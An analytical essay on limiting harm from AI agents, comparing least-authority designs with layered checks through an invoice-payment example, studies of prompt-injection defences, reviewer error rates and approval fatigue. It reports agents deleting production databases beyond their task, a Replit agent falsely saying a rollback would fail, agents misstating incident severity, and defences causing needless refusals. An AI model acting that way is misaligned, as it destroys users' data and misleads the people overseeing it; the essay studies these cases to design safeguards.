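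The paper cites three studies as evidence. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 and Mistral models before and after training meant to protect them from prompt injection. When a prompt contained two harmless exam questions, Llama 3 refused the second 4 percent of the time before training and 90 percent of the time after one kind of training. The model had apparently learned to treat text late in a prompt as suspect, because attacks in the training data tended to appear there. Adding one word common in attacks could also raise the rate of mistaken refusals by up to 50 percent.

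Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, gave similar models 97 tasks that required several steps. At the first step, before reading any outside material, undefended models failed in about 3 percent of the tasks, while models trained with either of two defenses failed in 47 to 77 percent. With the more damaging defense, timeouts rose from 13 to 36 percent for Llama and from 50 to 99 percent for Mistral. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* reports that such training raised timeouts from 13 percent to as high as 99 percent, which combines figures from these two base models. Meta's own defended version of Llama completed 85.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 86.6 percent for a slightly older undefended version, but it refused only 68 percent of attacks, compared with about 80 percent for its own base model. All the models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

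*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models. It gave ten frontier models a choice of skills (packages of instructions for particular kinds of work) and a choice of tools, some with broader powers than the request required. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.7, failed to choose a suitably narrow skill for 35.5 percent of the requests, and its success rate across both stages was only 14.3 percent. Broader tools are often easier to use because they need fewer details from the user. But the researchers didn't tell the models to prefer the least powerful option or show them how the options ranked, so the test measures what models choose without that guidance.

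The position paper also summarizes these results as showing that models abstain in under 1.5 percent of cases and otherwise err towards more authority. *FORTIS*, however, reports that GPT-5.4 gave no usable answer to 22.8 percent of the tool-selection requests, and GPT-5.5 to 14.6 percent. The tendency to overreach was strong across the models but less uniform than the summary implies.

Shawn Li and Yue Zhao, who wrote the position paper, also took part in all three studies. Together, the studies are good evidence that some defensive training works badly on small models and that larger models often overreach, but much weaker evidence that no training could work. The argument from missing information also has a gap, because users can tell the model what they have authorized. In the tool-selection part of *FORTIS*, the models received a document describing the limits of the skill, and failure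 rates still reached 96 percent in one setting. Those models had the information and failed to act on it, which is a reason not to rely on them but not evidence that the information was missing.

The case for an outside check doesn't depend on such a strong claim about training. A file server that refuses to delete a file protects it regardless of why the agent requested the deletion. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a system that intercepts a "pending action", one that an agent has produced but no tool has carried out. The system can also take earlier events in the session into account, and it applies stricter rules to payments and deletions.

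*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* goes further and treats the outside check as a reason to remove defenses from the model, while *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) treats the model's training as one layer among several. The second position seems safer wherever the outside check can't recognize the harm, and with payments it often can't. If A is "pay genuine invoices", a payment to a thief exceeds the grant, but a program needs some way to tell that the invoice is forged. If A is "pay anyone up to $5,000", a program can enforce the limit perfectly but will let the theft through. The first open problem the paper lists is how to specify authority for open-ended tasks. Firms solved much of this problem for ordinary purchases long before AI, by having different people record different facts.

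### Payment against an order and a delivery

*Integrity*, a Purdue University lecture on a 1987 paper by David Clark and David Wilson, explains that military security rules mainly protect secrets, while businesses usually care more about preventing improper changes to their data. Rules for businesses therefore have to limit what even authorized users can do. For example, many businesses don't let the person who enters an invoice also verify it.

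Suppose the firm that pays $1 million of invoices a month moves the right to make payments from its agent to a simple payment program. Purchasing staff enter each order, and warehouse staff record each delivery. The program pays an invoice only if it matches both records. It pays no more than the agreed price for the quantity delivered, marks the order as paid, and sends the money to the bank account listed in a supplier file that the agent can't change. The agent still reads the invoices, matches them to orders, and writes to suppliers about discrepancies.

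If every invoice is for goods, the agent can no longer send any of the $50,000 a day to an accomplice. The proof that H(A(t)) ≥ V assumed that the agent chose the recipients, but the agent no longer chooses them. A forged invoice fails because there is no order for it, and a duplicate fails because the program has already marked the order as paid. Honest mistakes also become less dangerous, because the agent no longer supplies account numbers that it might misread.

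Some harms remain. If the warehouse records 100 boxes when only 80 arrived, the program will pay for all 100. If this happens with four $5,000 invoices a month, the firm loses $4,000 a month, nearly as much as the $5,000 it saves by using the agent. A human clerk who relied on the same records would make the same payments, so the loss doesn't come from using an agent. But it does show that the structure can't guarantee correct payments when the records are wrong. The Cambridge course material *Commercial Security* notes that a firm can check such records by counting its stock.

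The protection also depends on the records being made by someone other than the agent. If the invoice agent could enter deliveries itself, requiring a delivery record would add very little. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports a case in which agents could misstate the severity of their own incidents. The misreporting did harm through an action the agents were authorized to take, and it got past both defenses in the study. The paper recommends checking what agents report about their own work as well as enforcing the limits on their actions.

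The agent could also lose the firm money by mistiming payments. If it has every bill paid 30 days early, the firm has $1 million less in its account than it should. At 6 percent interest a year, that costs $5,000 a month, which cancels the whole saving. If it has every bill paid a month late and suppliers charge a 1.5 percent late fee, the cost is $15,000 a month, and some suppliers may stop delivering. The program could prevent early payments by releasing each payment on its due date. But it can't pay an invoice that the agent never submits, so someone would still have to look for overdue orders.

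Some purchases also don't produce a delivery that someone can count. Suppose $150,000 of the monthly total is for services such as consulting and repairs, and the agent still decides which of those bills are genuine and whom to pay. It can then misdirect $7,500 on an average day, 85 percent less than before. The manager who ordered the work could record that it was done, but then the manager, rather than the agent, would be judging whether the bill is genuine.

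The authority that the agent loses doesn't disappear:

| Who | The worst they can do alone |
|---|---|
| The invoice agent | Cause early or late payments, leak prices, and misdirect $7,500 a day if it still decides on services |
| Purchasing staff | Order goods at inflated prices from a friend's company |
| Warehouse staff | Make the firm pay for ordered goods that never arrived |
| Whoever edits the supplier file | Redirect up to $50,000 a day of genuine payments |
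| Whoever maintains the payment program | Send out the whole $20 million, unless the bank enforces a cap |

Whoever edits the supplier file now has roughly the power that the agent had. The reorganization still helps because supplier details change far less often than payments are made. The agent handled 200 payments a month, while the firm might change the bank details of three suppliers a month, and a person could telephone all three to confirm the changes. The firm loses this advantage if it later lets the agent edit the supplier file too, perhaps because updating it is tedious.

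### Who joins the parts, and whether the work will split

Critics of structural safety can point out that all these designs leave broader authority with some other person or program. The shell still has authority over every file when cat has authority over only two, and somebody has to write the payment program's rules. In Drexler's model, whoever divides the plan into tasks decides what each agent may do. If that work needs judgment and an AI system does it, the sufficiency claim applies to that system instead.

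Advocates answer that the part that joins the others can be much simpler than they are. The shell opens the two files whose names the user typed, and the payment program compares a few numbers. Bernstein adds that programmers can use more laborious methods to eliminate bugs when there is little trusted code to examine. This is a good answer when the joining is mechanical, as it is for the $850,000 of goods the firm buys each month. It doesn't help with the other $150,000, which goes to consulting, until somebody finds a fact about that work that is as easy to check as a delivery.

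Some work is also difficult to divide in advance. An agent trying to find out why a website has failed may not know which of forty servers it needs until it has looked at several. But the work can be divided as it proceeds. In Miller and Shapiro's model, one program can give another a new capability while both are running, so the agent could start with permission to read the logs and later receive permission to restart one server. Drexler similarly expects agencies to work in increments and to plan for revisions.

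This reduces the agent's authority only if somebody is willing to refuse a request. If the agent can get permission to restart any server by giving a plausible reason, it has authority over all forty, even while it has permission for only one. Refusing well requires some understanding of the fault, so the person or program deciding may need to know nearly as much as the agent. How much useful work the agent can still do under such restrictions has to be measured.

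Drexler's critics also say that he compares a well-designed agency with a badly designed single agent. He counts bounded tasks as an advantage of agencies, but the critics are right that a firm can also give a single agent a budget and a deadline. The invoice example partly supports them, because the safer design still has only one AI agent. But that design is safer because the agent can no longer choose the recipient. If a budget had been the only limit, the agent could still have stolen $50,000 a day. An advocate can therefore drop the claim that many agents are better than one and still argue that the system that proposes a payment shouldn't also control the facts that justify it.

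The critics also worry that well-behaved parts may form a system that behaves badly, as companies full of decent people sometimes do, or that the parts may collude. Drexler replies that practical designs give the parts opposing roles, train them differently and restrict their communication. But he also allows one model to fill every role, in which case the parts would all have the same training. Suppose the firm replaces its purchasing and warehouse staff with copies of the model that handles its invoices. Planted text in a supplier's document might then lead the copies to produce a false order, a false delivery record and a matching invoice, which the payment program would pay.

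## The defense-in-depth reply: add independent checks around the same authority

Supporters of defense in depth largely accept the sufficiency claim for an agent acting alone, since an agent that can pay any supplier it chooses can also pay a thief. They would surround the agent with several different safeguards, so that serious harm requires all of them to fail. For example, a false order, a false delivery record and a matching invoice would get a thief paid only if nobody else noticed before the money was gone.

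Structural safety moves the choice of recipient from the agent to a program that consults records. Defense in depth leaves the choice with the agent, but someone else must approve the payment or have time to reverse it. A firm can therefore use defense in depth for work that nobody knows how to divide, such as deciding whether a consultant's bill is genuine. Christodorescu and colleagues describe safeguards at three levels: training that makes the model harder to hijack, restrictions that the surrounding system enforces, and approvals and monitoring by the user. They apply a lesson from computer security, that hardening one component helps but is rarely enough.

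### How each layer changes the loss

Let q be the probability that the agent attempts something harmful on a given day, p the probability that the attempt gets past the checks, L the money that leaves before anyone stops the agent, and r the share that the firm recovers. Then

expected loss = q × p × L × (1 − r).

For the agent that pays $50,000 of invoices a day and chooses the recipients, L is $50,000. With no safeguards before the evening check and no way to recover the money, p is 1 and r is 0.

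A second approver lowers p. Suppose a manager has to approve every payment and recognizes nine forgeries in ten. If the agent tries to send a thief the whole $50,000 at once, the firm loses $5,000 on average. A value limit makes the manager more effective. If no payment can exceed $10,000, the thief needs five of them, and the manager can stop the agent at the first one she recognizes. The first payment gets past her one time in ten, the first two get past her one time in a hundred, and so on, so the average loss is

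$10,000 × (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.00001) ≈ $1,111.

She could still miss all five, which would cost the firm $50,000, but at these rates that happens once in 100,000 attempts.

Monitoring usually lowers L only when combined with a rate limit. If the bank spreads the payments evenly over an eight-hour day, $6,250 leaves each hour, and someone who notices a problem within two hours can limit the loss to $12,500. Without the rate limit, the agent could send the whole $50,000 in the first minute.

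Delay gives the other safeguards time to work. If the bank holds every payment for a day, the firm can still cancel payments after the evening check. The firm can submit its bills a day earlier to avoid paying late. But if nobody checks the payments during the delay, it only postpones the theft.

Undo raises r, and it can cover more than bank transfers. For example, a storage service can keep deleted files for a few days in case the owner wants them back. Undo doesn't help with leaks, so the firm needs safeguards that act before information gets out, such as a mail program that holds outgoing messages for ten minutes.

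Backups limit the harm from destroyed data, as reversal does for payments. If the agent that maintains the ordering website deletes the database, a firm that copies it every night loses at most a day's orders and the time it takes to restore the rest. The backups have to be somewhere the agent can't reach. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call.

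These effects multiply. If the agent attempts a theft one day in a hundred, the firm without safeguards loses $500 a day on average. If a manager misses only a tenth of attempts, monitoring limits the loss to $12,500 and the bank recovers half, the average falls to 0.01 × 0.1 × $12,500 × 0.5, or $6.25 a day. That is one-eightieth of the original loss, and the agent still chooses whom to pay. However, the calculation assumes that thefts the manager misses are no harder than others for the monitor to notice or the bank to reverse.

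### Two people for one payment

Businesses required two signatures on a check long before they had computers. Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper helped make this practice, called separation of duty, a subject of computer security. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records a three-day meeting held in October 1987, in response to the paper, on how to define a model of information integrity.

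The simplest form of separation of duty assigns fixed roles, so that one clerk always prepares payment vouchers and another always issues the checks. A more flexible form lets the same clerk prepare some vouchers and issue checks for others, as long as nobody issues a check for a voucher they prepared. The system then has to record who did what to each voucher. A firm that runs several copies of one agent would probably want the flexible form, so that any copy could approve another's payments. But requiring two clerks helps because they're unlikely to make the same mistake or agree to steal, and copies of one model may do either.

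### Counting who has to take part

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, measured how far real agent systems require this kind of joint action. They listed 599 outcomes that matter for security, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of passwords. They then used the systems' source code and experiments to work out which combinations of participants could bring about each outcome. A participant can be the agent, the user or a second model that reviews the agent's requests.

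The central concept is the "minimal sufficient coalition", a group that can bring about an outcome but could not if any member left. The example is a bank that owes a client compensation. In the first version, the case handler has no access to payments, so no coalition can pay the client. In the second, the handler can pay directly and is a coalition of one. In the third, the handler can only request a payment and a reviewer can only approve it, so the smallest coalition that can pay has two members. If a reviewer were added to the second version only to watch, the two would not be a minimal coalition, because the handler could still pay alone.

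The second bank can produce one more outcome than the first. The third can produce the same outcomes as the second, but the added outcome now takes more than one participant. Chen and colleagues therefore report both the share of the 599 outcomes that each system can produce and the average size of the smallest coalition needed for each outcome it can produce.

They examined 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. The table shows nine of them, and those with the same result share a line.

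| Configuration | Outcomes available, of 599 | Average participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, with approval by the user or by a model | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 552 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 552 | 1.993 |

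Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to the 597 available in the approval modes, but it removes the need for a reviewer. In the approval modes, the agent can produce 318 outcomes (53 percent) alone and needs a reviewer for the other 279. In Full Access, it can produce all 599 alone. In Gemini CLI's Default mode, the user has to confirm 473 of the 552 outcomes. Switching on model review keeps the same outcomes available but requires a second model's agreement for all but 11 of them, which raises the average number of parties needed per outcome from 1.857 to 2.837.

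This is good evidence for part of the defense-in-depth reply. An agent system can keep nearly all its useful powers while the agent loses the ability to exercise many of them alone. Some restrictions change neither the system's powers nor what one participant can do alone. OpenCode's Plan mode, meant for planning, restricts the agent's built-in file editor, but a single participant can still produce the same 537 outcomes as in Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode, by contrast, removes powers and leaves only 76 outcomes available.

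Chen and colleagues also give each participant a score, averaged over all 599 outcomes. For each outcome, a participant gets 1 if it can produce the outcome alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it can't contribute. The Codex agent in the approval modes scores (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.764. If it starts a copy of itself, both score 0.764, because each can still do everything the original could. Requiring model review in Gemini CLI's Yolo mode, however, lowers the agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468. Adding agents therefore doesn't add checks unless the system requires their agreement.

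The study measures who can act, not how often harm occurs. It gives every outcome the same weight and counts a reviewer as a full participant even if that reviewer approves everything. An experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows how much these limits matter. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex with Full Access, 19.03 percent of the attacks succeeded. With automatic review, 5.83 percent did, so the reviewer prevented about 70 percent of the successful attacks. But attacks on Anthropic's recent models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average with no reviewer. Anthropic commissioned the test and competes with OpenAI, which has since updated its reviewer. Even so, a model's own resistance to attack can evidently make more difference than adding a reviewer.

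### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose that a forged invoice has to get past three checks and that each check misses one forgery in ten. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1 percent. Now add a 2 percent chance that a single cause defeats all three, perhaps a false entry in a supplier file that they all consult. The share becomes

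0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098,

or about 2.1 percent. Out of 1,000 forged invoices for $5,000 each, the firm now pays about 21 instead of one, and loses $105,000 instead of $5,000.

In general, if c is the chance of the shared cause and each of n checks otherwise misses a share m, the share that gets through is c + (1 − c)mⁿ. Adding checks shrinks only the second term. A fourth check in the example lowers the total from 2.10 percent to 2.01 percent, which would hardly justify its cost. Halving the chance of the shared cause instead lowers it to 1.1 percent. Once a firm has two or three reasonably good checks, it should work on making them different from one another.

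The shared cause of failure matters more when there is an attacker. With three independent checks, someone who sends a hundred different forgeries has about a 10 percent chance of getting at least one through. If each forgery also has a separate 2 percent chance of defeating every check at once, that chance rises to 88 percent. An attacker who discovers what the checks have in common can exploit it every time, so the 2 percent average is little help in predicting whether the next attack will succeed.

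A miss rate of 10 percent is realistic for a good automated reviewer. Anthropic reports that the model reviewing actions in Claude Code, its coding agent, let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands in one experiment. The model missed 12 percent of artificial attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, before improvements and 7 percent afterwards. The chance of a shared cause is harder to estimate, and most of the evidence comes from tasks other than approving actions.

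### Reviewers built on similar models

The cheapest second approver for an AI agent is another AI model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. This happened more often when the models came from the same developer or shared an architecture. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors, so a more accurate reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent.

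Using a different company's model doesn't solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by older versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a newer comparison of models that grade work against a rubric, found that two different kinds of judge tended to be wrong in the same places, and that using one to back up the other helped little. Shared training is one possible reason, but the human graders also disagreed with each other on some items, so not every "error" was clearly a model's mistake.

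*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives figures to compare with the example of the three checks. When models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

A firm can let any one reviewer block a payment, which is a better rule for a safety check than a majority vote. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so all of them failed together on only 1.6 percent. If each model had missed 30 percent of the questions independently, all 15 would have missed the same one about once in 70 million questions. Nearly all of the 1.6 percent therefore comes from something the models share, which may just be that some questions are hard. The figure happens to be close to the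 2 percent in the example, but answering questions about Colombian law is a different task from recognizing a forged invoice.

Giving every reviewer a veto also creates false alarms. If each of 15 reviewers wrongly objected to 2 percent of genuine payments, and did so independently, together they would block 26 percent of those payments. The firm can therefore give only so many reviewers a veto before its suppliers complain.

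A different kind of check should have less in common with the agent. A program that compares an invoice with an order number doesn't read the persuasive covering letter, and a phone call to the supplier doesn't depend on any model. A person is the obvious choice for a different kind of reviewer.

### People who approve by habit

In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, "approval fatigue" means that people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic later reported that users accept 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so this figure alone doesn't show that anyone was careless.

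Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task. At some point, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it, while the automated reviewer blocked the same commands in 937 cases. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated reviewer. But the decline within a session is what we would expect from fatigue.

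The results also show that the human layer would add little to the automated one. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, so the two together would have missed 110, or 10.4 percent instead of 11 percent. If their misses had been independent, the expected number would be about 100. The difference is small, but it suggests that the commands the model misses are also harder for people to recognize.

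Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through 18 simulated actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3 percent of these oversteps. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred all seven oversteps to the participants, who approved 46.1 percent.

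A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved 66.8 percent of the oversteps they were then asked about. Most of the oversteps were fairly mild, and some participants may have welcomed the extra help. These approvals are still a problem for a firm that wants its agent to stay within what it authorized.

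Some people stop reviewing the agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, including some of those 80, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the effect. For example, a person who sees only a command to run a script can't tell what the script will do.

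The cost of careful review explains much of this. Suppose a manager whose time costs $60 an hour reviews the firm's 200 monthly payments. If she spends five minutes on each, the review costs $1,000 a month, a fifth of the $5,000 the agent saves. If she spends half an hour on each, tracing the order and calling the supplier, the review costs $6,000, and the firm would do better without the agent. She is therefore under pressure to spend a few seconds on each payment.

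Asking reviewers to approve fewer actions seems more promising than asking them to try harder. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The system blocks the most dangerous, allows the least dangerous, and refers the rest to a person. In the invoice example, the manager might see only payments to new recipients and payments above $10,000. If there were eight a month, spending half an hour on each would cost $240.

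Another approach is to let the user approve a well-defined group of actions with one decision. Li, Khabra and colleagues built a system that asks the user to permit, for example, searches within the sales folder instead of every search the tool can make. It asks again when the agent tries to go further. On 984 recorded sequences of actions, it allowed 98.3 percent of the harmless calls without a prompt and caught 99.4 percent of the calls that exceeded the permission. These figures don't measure whether users choose sensibly when asked, and the user study had only 16 participants.

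The information in an approval prompt also matters. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, while prompts to approve a whole plan give more information. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concern the approach rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can reverse the action.

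### What official and academic bodies advise

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, advice by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat whatever arrives through the form as data. A language model doesn't distinguish internally between data and instructions, so he thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

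He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program, like the Tymshare compiler, that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. Designers should therefore assume that an attack will do as much harm as the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. That worst case is very close to H(A), and the advice amounts to an official endorsement of the sufficiency claim's second premise for any agent that reads text from strangers.

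He recommends layered safeguards, the most important of which are fixed rules outside the model that limit what the system can do. He favors dropping an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, so that an invoice agent couldn't pay anyone while reading a supplier's email. He also advises designers to make injection harder, for instance by marking outside text as data, and to be wary of products that claim to stop it. Monitoring should include failed requests, because attackers usually need several tries. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use of a language model. On this view, defense in depth reduces the risk of delegating a task, but the task may still be unfit to delegate.

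Christodorescu and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the same month, likewise want fixed rules at several levels to separate instructions from data, limit access to tools, and control where information can flow. They expect least privilege to be necessary against prompt injection but not sufficient alone. They also argue that asking a person to confirm every page an agent visits shifts the burden to someone who may lack the expertise or patience for it. They think it may be impossible to build provable defenses from probabilistic components, which would include a language model used as a reviewer.

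Microsoft recommends that companies use separate roles for reading and changing data, require extra approval before an agent deletes or exports anything or changes its own privileges, and grant rights that expire when the job is done. Each service the agent calls should check the agent's rights again instead of trusting that an earlier service did so. Companies should also practice shutting an agent down and reversing its actions, as they would test any other feature. Without that practice, they have little basis for assuming a large value of r.

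These sources all prefer fixed rules to model judgment wherever a rule is enough. This fits the evidence on correlated errors, since a spending cap doesn't depend on reading an invoice correctly. But a cap can't distinguish a consultant's genuine bill from a false one, which requires judgment.

### Reviewers need judgment too

Defenders of the sufficiency claim can reply that the layers only move the problem, because safety still depends partly on how the reviewer chooses to act. A reviewer who can reliably recognize a false consulting bill has to understand the work almost as well as the agent does, and has to want the firm to pay the right people. If the reviewer is an AI model, the firm is relying on that model's alignment and competence, and a human reviewer may, after fifty prompts, refuse only one dangerous request in twenty.

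This is correct, and it supports the argument's conclusion that restrictions on authority aren't enough. But the reviewer needs much less authority than the agent. In the third version of Chen and colleagues' bank, the reviewer can approve a payment but can't start one. A reviewer with bad aims could refuse every payment, which would anger some suppliers and cost the invoice firm late fees, but couldn't steal money without the agent's help. The firm can therefore add a second reviewer's judgment without giving anyone else the power to misdirect $50,000 a day.

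Reviewing can also be easier than doing the task. The agent has to find and interpret the relevant correspondence, while the reviewer can ask it for the evidence supporting one payment and refuse the payment if that evidence is poor. This advantage disappears if the agent chooses misleading evidence and the reviewer checks nothing else.

Because of the shared cause, the share of harmful acts that gets through can't fall below c, however many checks a firm adds. If c is 2 percent, the checks can make the demand on the agent at most 50 times easier to meet. For the corporate treasury that saved $50,000 a month, the savings would cover a $50 million theft only once in 1,000 months. If its checks let through 2.1 percent of attempts, the savings would cover one attempt every 21 months. With three fully independent checks, they would cover one every month.

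Layered checks can also expose a dangerous agent before it causes a loss, an advantage that the averages leave out. Checks that stop nearly 98 percent of attempts will usually block the agent's first attempt to steal $50 million, whereas without them the first sign of danger may be the loss itself. If somebody asks why the agent proposed the blocked payment and discovers the attempted theft, the treasury would stop using the agent.

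## Whether recorded harms needed more authority than the task did

The invoice firm and the corporate treasury are imaginary examples of what an agent could do under stated conditions. Recorded incidents can show what has gone wrong in practice, but people draw opposite lessons from them. When an agent deletes a company's database, some conclude that such agents can't be trusted, and others that nobody should have given the agent access to the database. To help decide between these conclusions, we can ask whether the same harm could have happened if the agent had held only the authority its task needed.

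### What the test can settle

Let b be the act that did the damage. The agent's actual grant, A, must have permitted b. If the necessary authority A(t) permitted it too, then

H(A(t)) ≥ L(b),

and the incident supports the sufficiency claim for any D up to L(b). If A(t) didn't permit b, the harm came from excess authority, and the incident is an argument for applying least authority properly.

The second result is not evidence that A(t) would have been safe, because another act within A(t) might have done serious damage. Suppose the agent with full access to the $20 million account had stolen $5 million. The theft would have required excess authority, but the tightest workable cap would still have left $50,000 a day at risk.

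The answer also depends on how the task is described and which grants the platform offered at the time. L(b) should be the loss remaining after any recovery, a figure that early reports often get wrong.

### A staging task and a token for domains

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of a system where programmers test changes. According to the company's founder (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), the agent encountered a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems.

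It needed a token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, without knowing that it carried full rights. A single call to Railway then took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

Fixing a fault in staging requires access to staging. A credential limited to staging would not have given access to the live data, even if the repair had involved deleting a staging volume. The harm in the PocketOS case therefore required more authority than the task did.

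Nobody had given the agent the token for this task, and agents in other 2026 incidents also gained access they hadn't been granted. But a usable token in a file the agent can read is part of its authority, whether or not anyone intended it to be.

Crane and Railway disagree about how easily PocketOS could have avoided this. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or one project, and within a project to one environment. Crane's token had the broadest scope available, though Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious.

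Each of them seems partly right. Narrower tokens existed, but none of the types Abdelwahab lists is just for managing domains. If Crane had limited his token to the live environment, it might still have been able to delete the live database. In that case, the most important mistake was leaving any credential for the live system where an agent working on staging could read it.

A token that really was limited to domains would have protected the database, but the agent could still have done harm with it. Whoever controls a company's domains can send its customers to another machine, as Netscape's hijacked DNS helper could. Managing domains therefore requires some dangerous authority, but the task the agent was actually doing required none.

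The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, the incident was partly a failure of competence, though nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. But a language model's after-the-fact explanation is weak evidence of what led to the act.

### What PocketOS lost, and what Railway changed

Reports of the loss conflict, mostly because they were written at different times. When Crane published his account on Saturday, more than 30 hours after the deletion, he had restored a three-month-old backup. He was rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and Railway had not been able to tell him whether it could recover the rest. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in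 an official incident monitor, lists "significant data loss".

Both parties later contradicted this. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane as posting on Sunday that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes", which Cooper confirmed to ABC News. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces another post in which Crane thanks God that Railway has recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

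The victim and the host agree about the recovery despite their opposing interests, so it is well established. The 30 minutes are counted from Cooper's contact with Crane, and the 30 hours from the deletion. It's less clear why the recovery had to wait until Sunday, since Cooper had already replied to Crane on X, according to Crane's first account.

PocketOS therefore seems to have lost no data permanently. But on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct those records. Neither he nor Railway has put a figure on the cost.

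Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour undo to the API. Agents can still delete volumes as part of their work, so the change doesn't make them less useful. Crane reported the loss within ten minutes, so with the API undo in place he could have reversed the deletion himself that afternoon.

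This matters more for a broader job than the one PocketOS's agent had. An agent that manages a company's hosting may need the right to delete live volumes, for example when the company moves to larger ones. Before the change, that agent could have destroyed the database using only the authority its job required, and the test would have supported the claim. Now the same deletion causes only an interruption if somebody notices within two days. The change doesn't limit tokens that give access to everything in an account.

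### A code freeze that was only an instruction

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in business software, was building an app by telling an agent from the company Replit what he wanted. On the ninth day the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr, he had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

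The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. He tried one anyway and got the data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. The agent's false statement could have done more damage than the deletion, because Lemkin might have believed it and given up.

During the freeze, Lemkin wanted an agent he could ask questions, which needed permission to read the code and perhaps the data, but not to change either. Even before the freeze, building an app required access only to a test database. The agent could delete live records because development and live data shared one database, which Lemkin says he hadn't realized. It could not have deleted them if it had had only the authority its tasks required.

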